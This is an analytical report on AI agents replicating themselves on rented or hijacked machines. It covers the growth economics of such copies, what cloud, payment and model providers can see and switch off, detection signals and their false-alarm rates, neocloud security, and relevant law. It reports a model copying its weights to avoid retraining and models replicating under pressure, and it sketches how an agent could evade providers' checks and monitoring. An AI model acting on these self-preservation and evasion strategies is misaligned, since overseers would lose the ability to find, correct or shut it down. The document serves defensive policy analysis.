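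Models have tried to copy themselves in experiments designed to provoke it. Air and colleagues cite one in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights to an outside server in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. In another study, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when under pressure and with access to a computing cluster. An agent on a cluster may have ordinary reasons to start copies, such as handling more requests, so replication isn't necessarily an attempt to escape.

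A person could also release a self-replicating agent on purpose, in which case it wouldn't matter whether models replicate spontaneously. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes a project called Automaton whose creator wants to do roughly this.

### Copies on hijacked home devices

Most machines that hackers can easily take over don't have a data-centre GPU. In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether models could spread across cheap devices instead, such as unbranded Android TV boxes.

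The researchers split Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open Google model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 boxes costing about $55 each. Tom's Hardware reports that the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. In another test, GLM-5.2 tried to spread a model across eight simulated Android devices left open to anyone. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

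GLM-5.2 was far too big for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device instead of copying itself. None of the other open models completed the sequence on its own. No model was therefore both small enough to run on the devices and capable enough to spread reliably.

Anthropic expects this gap to close, and roughly projects that models small enough for cheap devices may be able to replicate by the end of 2026. Small models also did better when they could learn from earlier copies. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report on the study, a model with nine billion parameters set itself up in 45% of attempts, and in between 61% and 84% when each generation passed its notes to the next.

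Even a successful outbreak would provide little computing power. According to Centrum.cz, Anthropic estimates that a network as large as Kimwolf, a network of hijacked Android devices, could run about 133,000 copies of a model, with the combined power of at most 40 H100s. Anyone could rent 40 H100s at $2.50 an hour each, which comes to $100 an hour or $72,000 a month. The hijacked network would be much harder to use, but no provider could end the rental. It would also spread slowly, because the smaller model took between 28 and 51 hours to set itself up.

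Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's study, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits when people worry about open ones. But it acknowledged the limits of the work. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes its researchers as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) adds that the experiments didn't demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

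Anthropic also mentions a form of replication closer to renting. A model could trick people into giving it credit for computing power, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. A copy that relied on this, or on honest work, would have to keep paying its bills.

### What a rented copy has to earn

Renting one A100 for 30 days at $1 to $2 an hour costs $720 to $1,440. A copy that earns less than this will lose its machine when its money runs out. To multiply, it has to earn more than the rent, because each new copy needs a deposit and some hours of GPU time before it earns anything.

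Suppose each copy earns v dollars an hour and costs c dollars an hour to run. Setting up another copy costs k dollars, and a fraction s of the copies is shut down every hour. If there are N copies and they spend their whole profit on making more, they make N × (v − c)/k new copies an hour and lose N × s. Their numbers grow only if:

(v − c)/k > s

A copy lasts 1/s hours on average, so the condition requires each copy to earn enough profit in its lifetime to pay for more than one successor. The table shows two sets of values, both invented for illustration.

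| | Profitable and hard to find | Barely profitable and easier to find |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per hour (v) | $2.50 | $1.60 |
| Running cost per hour (c) | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Cost of a new copy (k) | $200 | $200 |
| Average lifetime (1/s) | 30 days | 10 days |
| New copies per copy per hour, (v − c)/k | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Fraction shut down per hour (s) | 0.0014 | 0.0042 |
| Successors each copy can pay for | 3.6 | 0.12 |
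| Result | Numbers double about every 8 days | Numbers halve about every 8 days |

A difference of only 90 cents an hour in earnings makes a tenfold difference in profit. In the profitable case, growth would also stop if copies lasted less than 8.3 days on average, because a copy needs that long to earn $200. Shutting copies down quickly can therefore stop growth even if nobody can prevent new ones from starting.

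In the profitable case, one copy would become 1,000 in about 80 days, and those copies would then have to earn a total of $1.8 million a month. That is over 160 times Hodge's highest estimate of what all agents spend through x402 in a month. The estimate covers spending through one payment system, not income, but it gives no sign of a large economy in which agents support themselves.

### What the growth condition omits

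The formula describes averages, but a small population can die out through bad luck. In the profitable case, if shutdowns and new copies occur at random, a population that starts with one copy still has a 28% chance of dying out. Someone also has to pay for that first copy.

Shutdowns may not be independent either, since copies that share a wallet, a provider or a security flaw could all disappear on the same day. The formula also counts every installation as a success. At Qwen3.6-27B's 57% success rate after taking control, a $200 set-up would cost about $350 per working copy, though the population in the profitable case would still grow.

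Each copy would probably earn less as the copies multiplied, since 1,000 copies offering the same service would compete with one another. They would also compete for GPUs, whose prices were already rising in 2026. However, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies better at making money or avoiding detection would gradually replace the others, as in natural selection. *Personality Self-Replicators* makes the same argument about harness-only copies, which can change by editing their own text files. Providers would presumably learn too, so it's hard to tell which side would improve faster.

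The formula doesn't apply to stolen machines. A copy that pays nothing for its GPU doesn't need an income, and its growth depends on how quickly it can find and break into new machines. That is why Palisade's simulator can produce thousands of copies without any of them earning money.

### Could copies become numerous?

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) argues that no decisive barrier would prevent agents from getting resources, multiplying and avoiding shutdown, although its writers disagreed about the scale this could reach.

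An agent could plausibly get around individual obstacles. If one GPU provider asked for a passport, the agent could try a less careful provider or pay a person to open the account. It could pay other people to buy gaming cards in shops and plug them in at home. Copies could work in small groups with no information about one another, so that finding one group wouldn't reveal the rest. Criminal hackers already use most of these methods, and the police have trouble stopping them.

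Sceptics reply that even copies that get around these obstacles have to make a profit. A copy with its own A100 pays the full price of the GPU even when it is idle. A company running the same open model can serve many customers at once on each GPU and charge them less. Better-funded companies also offer stronger models. A customer who wants a report written or a program fixed has little reason to pay a rogue copy of Qwen $2.50 an hour. Competition from lawful businesses would therefore push a copy's earnings from lawful work down towards the cost of its GPU or below it, as in the barely profitable case.

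*Personality Self-Replicators* is more optimistic about what agents could earn, because they can work for much less than a person. But a rogue copy would mainly compete with other AI models rather than people. The essay also mentions agents that try to support themselves through prediction markets, small jobs and new cryptocurrencies. It says that many fail and some succeed, but that real successes are very hard to separate from hype.

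Fraud could pay better because law-abiding companies don't compete for that money, though human criminals do, and they can use the same open models. Fraud also gives victims, banks and the police a reason to look for the copies, so it would probably increase both the copies' earnings and the rate at which they are shut down.

A related objection is that rogue copies would fall further behind as AI companies released better models. This objection is strong for copies of a stolen model, which nobody would update. It is weaker for copies that use open models, because they could download a better one whenever a developer published it. They would still be behind the best closed models, but so would many of the businesses and criminals they compete with.

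The sceptics' argument seems stronger on scale than on persistence. A few hundred copies spread over dozens of providers could be hard to eliminate while using a negligible share of the world's GPUs. They might send spam or run scams for years without having enough computing power to train a better model.

METR has since concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, poses little risk of rogue replication because it is a small advance over GPT-5. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. The conclusion doesn't cover later models, and the success rate of OpenAI's models in Palisade's test rose from 0% with GPT-5.1 to 33% with GPT-5.4 in about four months.

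## Who can see and stop an agent on rented machines

Even a copy that pays its own rent depends on outside companies. One supplies the machine, another moves the money, and in many cases a third runs the model. Each has some records of the agent and can cut off the service it provides, but none has a complete record. The table shows what each company can usually see and stop, though contracts vary. For example, some business customers have agreements under which a model's developer doesn't store their text.

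| Party | What it can observe | What it can switch off | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The harness's record of the session, the machines on the account and the bill | The harness, the keys it uses and every machine on the account | What the agent does through accounts or machines it got elsewhere |
| Maker of the harness | Little if users run the program themselves, but whole sessions if the maker hosts it | Only a harness it hosts | What people do with copies they have downloaded |
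| Model's developer | For a model it hosts, all text going in and out, and the customer's account | The account, or the model for everyone | Anything the harness doesn't send back to the model, and all use of its open-weight models on other people's hardware |
| Cloud provider | The account, the bill, the network traffic and how hard the hardware is working | The rental and the account | What the job is for, and whether a person or an agent ordered it |
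| Payment provider | Who paid whom, when and how much | Further payments | What the customer did with the machine |

The operator can see the most of what an agent does and has the most ways to stop it, so spending caps and approvals work best at the operator's level. But an operator may be asleep, or may want the agent to do harm.

One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, makes both Claude Code and the Claude models it runs on. In Palisade's copying experiment, by contrast, the larger Qwen model ran in OpenAI's harness, Codex. Codex is open source, so OpenAI could not have switched those copies off.

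Two companies can also split the role of cloud provider. A marketplace such as Hyperbolic or io.net knows the customer, while the owner of the hardware can see how much power it uses and shut it off. Someone with a complaint might have to find both companies.

### A commercial model and an open-weight model

An operator running Claude Code on a laptop might let it rent one H100 overnight. If the rented machine starts scanning other companies' networks for weaknesses, the GPU provider can see the traffic and look up the account, but it can't tell that a Claude model wrote the commands. Anthropic has the text of the commands, but would have to pick them out from those of all its other customers.

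As with the Hyperbolic agent that ran on GPT-4, ending the rental would stop only the job, and closing the Anthropic account would stop only the agent. To stop both, the operator can cancel the key that lets the agent rent machines, then stop the harness, then end the rental from the provider's website. Ending a rental often erases the disk, so anyone who wants to investigate should first disconnect the machine from the network and copy its files.

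If the operator instead puts Qwen3.6-27B and the harness on the rented GPU, Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, receives no text from the agent and has no account to close. Alibaba could withdraw the model from public download, but that wouldn't affect a copy already on the machine. Air and colleagues point out that such a copy needs nothing from outside once the transfer is complete.

| Who acts | Commercial model, with the harness on a laptop | Open-weight model and harness on the rented GPU |
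|---|---|---|
| Operator | Can stop the agent and the job | Can stop both by ending the rental |
| Maker of the harness | Can stop the agent only if it hosts the harness | Can't stop the agent |
| Model's developer | Can stop the agent, but not a job already running | Can't stop the agent |
| Cloud provider | Can stop the job, and can close the account to prevent new orders | Can stop the agent and the job together |
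| Payment provider | Can block new payments, so the job ends when the credit does | Can block new payments, so the agent ends when the credit does |

In the second case, where the model itself runs on the rented machines, the developer can no longer stop the agent. The provider still can, and it has more control than in the first case because ending the rental also stops the model.

But a provider can end only its own rentals. The four machines in Palisade's chain came from three companies, HyperStack, Spheron and JarvisLabs. All three would have had to act to stop every copy, and none could have counted the copies from its own records. Any copy that survived could have started copying itself again.

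### What a provider can infer without reading customers' data

A provider could learn more by looking at the files on customers' machines, but a hospital or a bank wouldn't rent from a company that did this routinely. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers often don't need to. From data they mostly collect already, they could work out roughly what type of job a customer is running and how much computing power it has used. They would need access to the customer's code and data to learn what data a model is trained on or whether the customer has tested it for safety.

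A provider can calculate from the bill alone the most computing a customer could have done. Eight H100s rented for 30 days provide 5,760 GPU-hours. At each chip's full speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, that comes to about 2 × 10²² operations, less than a 20,000th of what Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 4, so the provider can rule out that the customer trained a frontier model on those machines. It can't tell from the bill whether the customer trained a small model, ran a chatbot or left the machines idle.

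Network records also show how much data was transferred and the addresses at each end, even if encryption hides the content. If 119 GB arrives from Hugging Face shortly after a machine starts, the customer has probably downloaded a large model. The Qwen model that Palisade's Claude and GPT agents copied was that size.

Hardware readings also give clues about what a GPU is being used for. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA's GPUs already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. The jobs included training, answering questions with language models, rendering video and mining cryptocurrency. From these readings, a program could tell with 98.2% accuracy whether a GPU was training a model. It wrongly classified about 3%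 of the other jobs as training. It was almost as accurate with five seconds of readings as with 30.

Training stands out because it involves more than producing an answer. The program first calculates the model's answer, then works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, and finally updates the weights. Working backwards takes about twice as many operations as calculating the answer. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the weight update is especially easy to recognise in a GPU's power draw. By measuring the power of a single H200, they distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, without relying on reports from the machine's own software.

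These results are impressive, but they don't show that a provider could identify a rogue agent. A copy of an agent mostly runs a model, so both methods should put it in the same category as an honest customer's chatbot. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) left open whether a provider's data could show that someone is using a model for a cyberattack, and neither of the newer papers settles the question.

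The readings are also harder to interpret when customers share a GPU. Providers can use virtualisation to divide one GPU among several customers, giving each what looks like a separate machine. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), this hides the low-level readings and prevents a provider from telling which customer is using the computing power.

Providers vary in how much they monitor. When the research firm SemiAnalysis tested GPU providers, it found one whose monitoring system recorded how busy each customer's GPUs were, how much storage they used, and how many requests their AI models were answering. A provider that runs a cluster for its customers can easily collect this data, but one that hands over a bare machine and a login may see little more than the bill, the network traffic and the power draw.

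### Why honest customers look the same

Air and colleagues list signs that could reveal a self-replicating agent, including large file transfers, new programs for running models, unusual patterns of GPU use and network scanning. Most of these are ordinary events at a company that rents out GPUs.

| What the provider sees | How it could involve an unauthorised copy | An ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
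| More than 100 GB arrives on a new machine | The agent is copying a model's weights | The customer is downloading an open model |
| A new program starts answering requests | The copy has started working | The customer has launched a chatbot |
| One account orders several machines within an hour | The agent is multiplying | The customer's service has become busy |
| A GPU works at a steady rate all night | The copy is carrying out its task | The customer is processing a large set of documents |
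| A machine scans thousands of outside addresses | The agent is looking for machines to break into | A security firm is doing authorised research |

Scanning is the most useful sign because few honest customers do it. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported ROME because of this kind of traffic and signs of mining. The other signs are weak evidence on their own. Air and colleagues found that agents set up their copies differently from one run to the next, so a provider couldn't rely on searching for one known arrangement of files.

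Even an accurate detector would produce many false alarms, because unauthorised copies are presumably very rare. Suppose five of a provider's 10,000 rented machines run such copies. Nobody has published a detector for them, but one with the same error rates as Rahman and Tajdari's detector for training would probably find all five. It would also flag about 306 honest customers, so only one alert in 62 would be right. If each alert took 20 minutes to check, staff would need about 100 hours to check them all. If the provider shut down every flagged machine automatically, about 300 customers would lose their work.

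A provider can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but it may then miss real cases. Rahman and Tajdari expect cloud companies to make this choice with their training detector, while a regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms. Combining signs should also help. A new account that downloads a model is unremarkable, but a provider would have good reason to call if the account also scanned the internet and paid with a stolen card. Often the easiest check would be to ask the account holder, who may know at once whether they placed the order.

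Customers might also prove that their jobs are harmless. Heim and colleagues suggest "confidential computing", which keeps data hidden from the provider while it is in use and could let a customer prove specific facts about a job without revealing the rest. They say this needs more research, and it would help only with facts somebody has thought to ask about.

People outside the data centre also have trouble interpreting what they see. In November 2026, computer failures hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence could be responsible. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), investigations pointed instead to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

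### An hour to copy, two weeks to notice

In Palisade's tests, an agent took 30 to 60 minutes to set up a copy on another machine. Companies usually take much longer to notice an intruder. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's security consulting business, reports a median of 14 days between the start of an intrusion and its discovery, up from 11 the year before. For espionage and for North Korean workers who got jobs under false identities, the median was 122 days. Companies found the first evidence themselves in 52% of all cases.

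Fourteen days is 336 hours, long enough for one machine to make 336 to 672 copies one after another. This only compares speeds, since many attempts fail and hundreds of attacks would probably attract attention sooner than one. Mandiant's figure comes mostly from human intruders, many of whom move slowly and try to stay hidden.

The known cases involving agents ended sooner. Hugging Face contained the July intrusion within about four days, and the UK institute stopped its test runs after about three. At the speed in Palisade's tests, three days would still be long enough to make at least 72 copies of an agent.

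The 14-day figure may be too low for a machine that an agent has rented normally, because there is no break-in to detect. The first sign might be a complaint from a third party, or a charge on a monthly bill that an operator doesn't recognise. But once the provider knows which machine to stop, it can do so in seconds, without first working out how an intruder got in.

Old records matter if an agent goes unnoticed for a long time. Kutscher warns that many companies keep logs for 90 days, while intruders using one type of malware stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. A provider that had deleted its records could still shut down the last copy in a chain, but it might not be able to trace the earlier ones.

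A company can respond faster when it controls most of the system. An AI company that runs its own model in its own harness on its own hardware is the operator, harness maker, developer and cloud provider. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly have started a small unauthorised deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to stop it.

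After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reportedly gave its staff 30 minutes to clear any severe monitoring alert about an agent before the activity shuts down automatically. The details are uncertain because they come from *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs*, a blog post by the software company MindStudio that draws on other reports. If they are accurate, an agent would have time to make perhaps one copy after the alert, instead of hundreds, because the fastest copies in Palisade's tests took about 30 minutes.

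A GPU provider would find it hard to adopt the same rule. OpenAI's system reads the model's written reasoning, in which an agent may state what it is trying to do. The provider sees only the outside signs, which produce many false alarms, and each false alarm would shut down a paying customer's machines. It might work better for the provider to pause new orders from a suspicious account for half an hour while someone contacts the customer, and leave the existing machines running.

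### Sutskever's warning about neoclouds

A provider can end a rental only while it controls its own systems. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, thinks agents could take that control away. "Neoclouds have limited cybersecurity," he wrote on X, according to Asianet Newsable. He predicted that the next agents to go rogue successfully would "try taking over a neocloud to run more copies". He urged these companies to greatly strengthen their security and asked firms with good security models to help.

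Nikesh Arora, who heads the security company Palo Alto Networks, replied that Sutskever should send the neoclouds to him. His company sells the products they would need, so the reply also promoted his business. Asianet Newsable reported that two of the largest neoclouds already had security measures. CoreWeave lists login controls, encryption, network controls and protection for the containers that hold customers' programs. Nebius has tightened its own controls and formed a partnership with the security company CrowdStrike. Almost any cloud company could produce a similar list, and such a list isn't enough to tell whether the measures would stop a group of capable agents.

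Independent testing suggests that Sutskever is right about the general weakness. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes SemiAnalysis's detailed tests of 25 providers between April and July 2026. At some providers, the testers could see information about other customers, including banks, telephone companies and one country's national intelligence agency. In the worst case, they could run commands on another customer's machines, which they demonstrated on a second account of their own. They used only flaws that were already public, some for more than three years.

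The providers did fix the problems. SemiAnalysis gave each 90 days, and reports that in every case it received written confirmation or checked the repair itself. But it knows of only one neocloud, Together, that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Without such payments, a provider is more likely to depend on its own staff or a volunteer to find the next flaw.

SemiAnalysis publishes a rating of GPU providers, so it benefits if customers worry about the differences between them. It also does not name most of the providers with serious flaws, which makes its findings hard to check. Outdated programs are not limited to neoclouds, since Microsoft's Azure also failed one of the version checks.

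These flaws would matter even if an agent rented its first machine honestly. A provider that separates its customers properly can switch off a misbehaving machine without affecting anyone else. If the separation is weak, the agent can spread to other customers' machines, and the provider would have to disconnect innocent customers to be sure of stopping it. In the extreme case that Sutskever describes, agents would control the software that the provider uses to monitor and end rentals. Staff could still cut the power or the network cables, but they would first have to realise that they could no longer trust what the software showed them.

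No public case of this kind is known. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes agents that break into other systems or out of their own from agents that escape fully. Both kinds of break-in and breakout have happened, but full escape was still hypothetical in October 2026. Sutskever's prediction can come true only if an agent escapes fully. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt looked for evidence that AI has changed how often people report security flaws. They expected a large effect but found little in most of the software they examined.

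Attacks on companies that supply computing power and AI tools are nevertheless common. At the end of November, *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) listed several from the previous few weeks. Intruders had breached Lightning AI, which rents out GPUs, and a breach at Fireworks, which runs open models for other companies, had affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. The hosting company Railway and the coding harness OpenCode had lost users' API keys. Nanos and colleagues don't attribute any of these attacks to rogue agents.

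Large AI companies already protect themselves against providers with weak security. According to SemiAnalysis, they generally rent whole machines rather than share them, and give the provider only read-only access to its own systems. This makes it harder for an intruder at the provider to steal a model's weights. But the provider can also see and do less if the customer's own agents misbehave, so the customer has to do more of the monitoring.

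## Laws, company policies and the duties of cloud providers

A GPU provider can end a rental in seconds, but US law doesn't generally require it to verify the customer's identity. The federal government proposed such a requirement in 2024 but seems never to have finalized it. A rule from November 2026 requires some data centres to investigate their customers, but it is meant to keep computing power from China, not to control agents.

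### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

On January 19, 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules that would make US cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Foreign hackers were renting American servers for an attack and then quickly moving to new ones, which made them hard to trace. In October 2023, President Biden added a requirement to report foreigners who train large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), covers both requirements.

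Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have to collect a name, address, email address, phone number, payment details and the internet addresses used to manage the account. It would then have to verify the customer's identity, though it could choose how. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have to check anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25%. These requirements would also apply to free trials. A provider that broke the rule could face a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 20 years.

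The proposal would allow payment in cryptocurrency, but the provider would have to record the wallet's address along with the customer's name. This requirement would change little for an agent using its operator's account. The proposal defines a customer as an "individual or entity who contracts with an IaaS provider" to create or maintain an account (IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, means rented computing). An agent that places an order on an existing account doesn't become a new customer, so its order wouldn't trigger a new check.

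Once the provider had established that the account holder and owners were American, the rule wouldn't apply to the account. A developer in California could then let an agent rent a hundred machines overnight without the provider having to do anything more. A developer in France would have to pass a check when opening the account and perhaps again later, but not each time the agent rented a machine.

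An agent would have more trouble opening its own account. It is neither an individual nor an organisation, so an honest application should fail. The agent would have to use a real person's identity, with or without that person's consent.

The reports on AI training would also miss most of what agents do with rented GPUs. A provider would have 15 days to report a foreign customer's training run if the resulting model could help with cyberattacks. The report would include the estimated number of operations, the dates, the type of chip and how the customer protects the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security postponed setting the exact technical threshold, but it started from a definition that covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model for $7 would probably fall below it. Installing and running a copy of an existing model isn't training,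 so a self-replicating agent could spread without triggering a report.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the original basis for the training reports. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* as proposed but not finalised. Its copy of the text dates from March 2025, so the entry may not reflect the rule's status in 2026, but no final version seems to have appeared since.

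### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Since the early 2020s, the US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close this route.

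Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will provide a lot of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or about two dozen other restricted countries. The data centre's operator may also need a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also applies if a permitted customer trains or supplies models for a restricted company.

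The supplier must ask about the data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This gives data centres a strong commercial reason to identify large customers, because otherwise they may not get more chips.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 16,000 units, so it takes about 750 H100s to reach the threshold. Renting that many for 30 days at $2.50 an hour each would cost $1.35 million. The total includes all linked data centres, so a company can't avoid the rule by renting 400 GPUs in each of two connected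 buildings.

WilmerHale calls this threshold "notably low", and it is low for a company training large models. But 750 H100s could hold 57 copies of the large open model GLM-5.2, and an agent that rents one machine is far below the limit.

The rule also depends on where a company has its headquarters. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises data centres to ask who signed the contract and who ultimately benefits from the computing. Those questions would also be useful for a rogue agent, but the agent has no headquarters, and it may be using the account of a lawful US company.

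Courts may reject parts of the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that providing computing power wasn't an export, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. It then supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over remote access. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and WilmerHale doubts whether the Bureau has authority for everything in the rule without it.

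### Checks in other places

An earlier US rule, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), allows some chip exports to China if, among other conditions, the recipient checks its customers rigorously to prevent unauthorised remote access. Here too, the government is concerned with who the customer is, not whether a person or a program places the order.

India has a much broader law. In April 2022, its computer-security agency, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud companies and virtual private network (VPN) services to record each customer's validated name, address and reason for renting, and keep the records for five years. China's Cybersecurity Law requires real names for several kinds of online service, and large Chinese cloud companies ask for them before renting out servers in mainland China.

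One of the machines in Palisade's copying chain was in India. A record of who rented it would have led an investigator to Palisade, but wouldn't have stopped the copy, because it got in through a flaw in the machine's website.

Payment rules may also get stricter. In June 2026, US financial regulators proposed requiring companies that issue dollar-linked tokens to verify the identities of their account holders (*Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program*, Federal Register, 2026). This would probably affect few agents directly, because an agent can receive tokens such as USDC from its operator or an exchange without having an account with the issuer.

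### Who pays for an agent's order

When an agent rents computing power, its operator usually owes the money. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can act without a person reviewing what it does, and lets two such programs form a contract even if nobody knew about the deal or read its terms. An operator therefore can't avoid paying a GPU bill just by showing that they didn't know the agent had rented the machine.

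The Act lets people cancel some transactions made by mistake, such as when someone types the wrong number into an automated website that gives no chance to correct it. This protection doesn't cover mistakes made by a person's program. It also applies only if the person has received no benefit from the deal, and an operator can't give back GPU time the agent has already used.

Courts may hold people to trades their programs make, even at extreme prices, as a Singapore case shows. In 2017, a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led trading programs to exchange coins at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, the trader that had profited, sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 in 2020. Because a program can't know anything, the court considered what the programmer had known when writing it. The programs in that case followed fixed rules, so a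 court might reason differently about a language model, whose operator can't predict each choice.

Providers' contracts usually settle who is responsible without going to court. Amazon's customer agreement, for example, makes customers responsible for all activity under their account, authorised or not, unless Amazon's breach of the agreement caused it. In the earlier example of three rentals under a $50 cap, the operator would owe the full $144. The operator could complain to the connector's developer, but open-source licences normally exclude the developer's liability.

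If an agent rents a machine with a colleague's key, the provider will probably bill the colleague, who has to recover the money from the agent's operator. The provider may waive the bill as a favour, as cloud companies sometimes do after a theft. No published ruling seems to deal with a GPU that an agent rented against its operator's instructions.

### Who answers for the damage

Liability for harm to other people is harder to assign than liability for a bill, because no contract covers it. Someone whose server an agent has damaged would normally have to show that the operator, or perhaps the model's developer, failed to take reasonable care. An operator who gave an agent hacking tools and left it unsupervised for a weekend would have a weak defence. Setting a spending cap, using a sandbox and reading the approval requests would make the defence stronger, even if the agent got around all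 three.

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund. The tribunal rejected what it understood to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. California has since passed a law, AB 316, that prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was more at fault.

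Criminal law fits these cases poorly because hacking offences generally require intent. Intent is easy to show for the criminals who wrote the mining agent's instructions, but it would be much harder to show for an operator who asked for a training run and whose agent attacked a stranger's server. The victim might then be able to sue, but the police might have nobody to charge.

### How the companies' rules on replication changed

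AI companies publish policies that set thresholds for dangerous abilities. If a model reaches one, the company has to add safeguards before it can release the model or, in some cases, continue developing it. Two of these policies used to include a threshold for self-replication.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally made autonomous replication a trigger for its "ASL-3" safeguards, which include stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. According to Air and colleagues, version 2 made it a "checkpoint" in 2024, and version 3 removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds in 2026. Under version 2, reaching the checkpoint would prompt more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic also gave more weight to automated AI research. A later edition of version 2 set one threshold at a model that could fully replace an entry-level,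 remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and another at a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress.

OpenAI made a similar change. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, gave the highest risk rating to a model that could survive profitably and replicate in the outside world with minimal human direction. OpenAI promised not to develop such a model further until it had reduced the risk. Version 2, from April 2025, moved replication to a list of research topics, so the ability "no longer gates releases", as Air and colleagues put it. OpenAI sets binding thresholds only for risks that meet several criteria, including being plausible, measurable and severe, and it judged that replication didn't yet meet them all.

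Version 2 does have thresholds for self-improvement. A model counts as "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. One way for it to reach "Critical" is to make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

There is a reasonable case for these changes. Replication alone may do little damage if copies struggle to earn enough to pay for their computing power, and a model that can automate research could have much larger effects. Anthropic's change may also matter less than it seems, because the company has applied ASL-3 safeguards to its most capable models since May 2025 out of concern about biological and other weapons.

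OpenAI moved replication off its main list in April 2025, and within a year its models had become much better at Palisade's copying test. Replication has also become easier to measure, since Palisade and the UK's AI Security Institute have both published tests. Anthropic's ASL-3 restrictions on use target weapons, so they do little to prevent a customer's agent from installing Qwen on a rented machine. No company's release policy would stop someone who already has an open model, but a replication threshold would at least make a developer explain publicly why it was releasing a model that replicates well.

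### European and Californian law

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four specific risks, including loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The code lists self-replication, self-improvement and power-seeking as possible sources of this risk. It also gives developers five days to report a serious security breach, including one in which a model sends out a copy of its own weights.

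California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety policy and follow it, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The policy must cover catastrophic risks from using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight. Developers must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessment of these risks. Most other rules for AI products apply only when a company offers something to the public.

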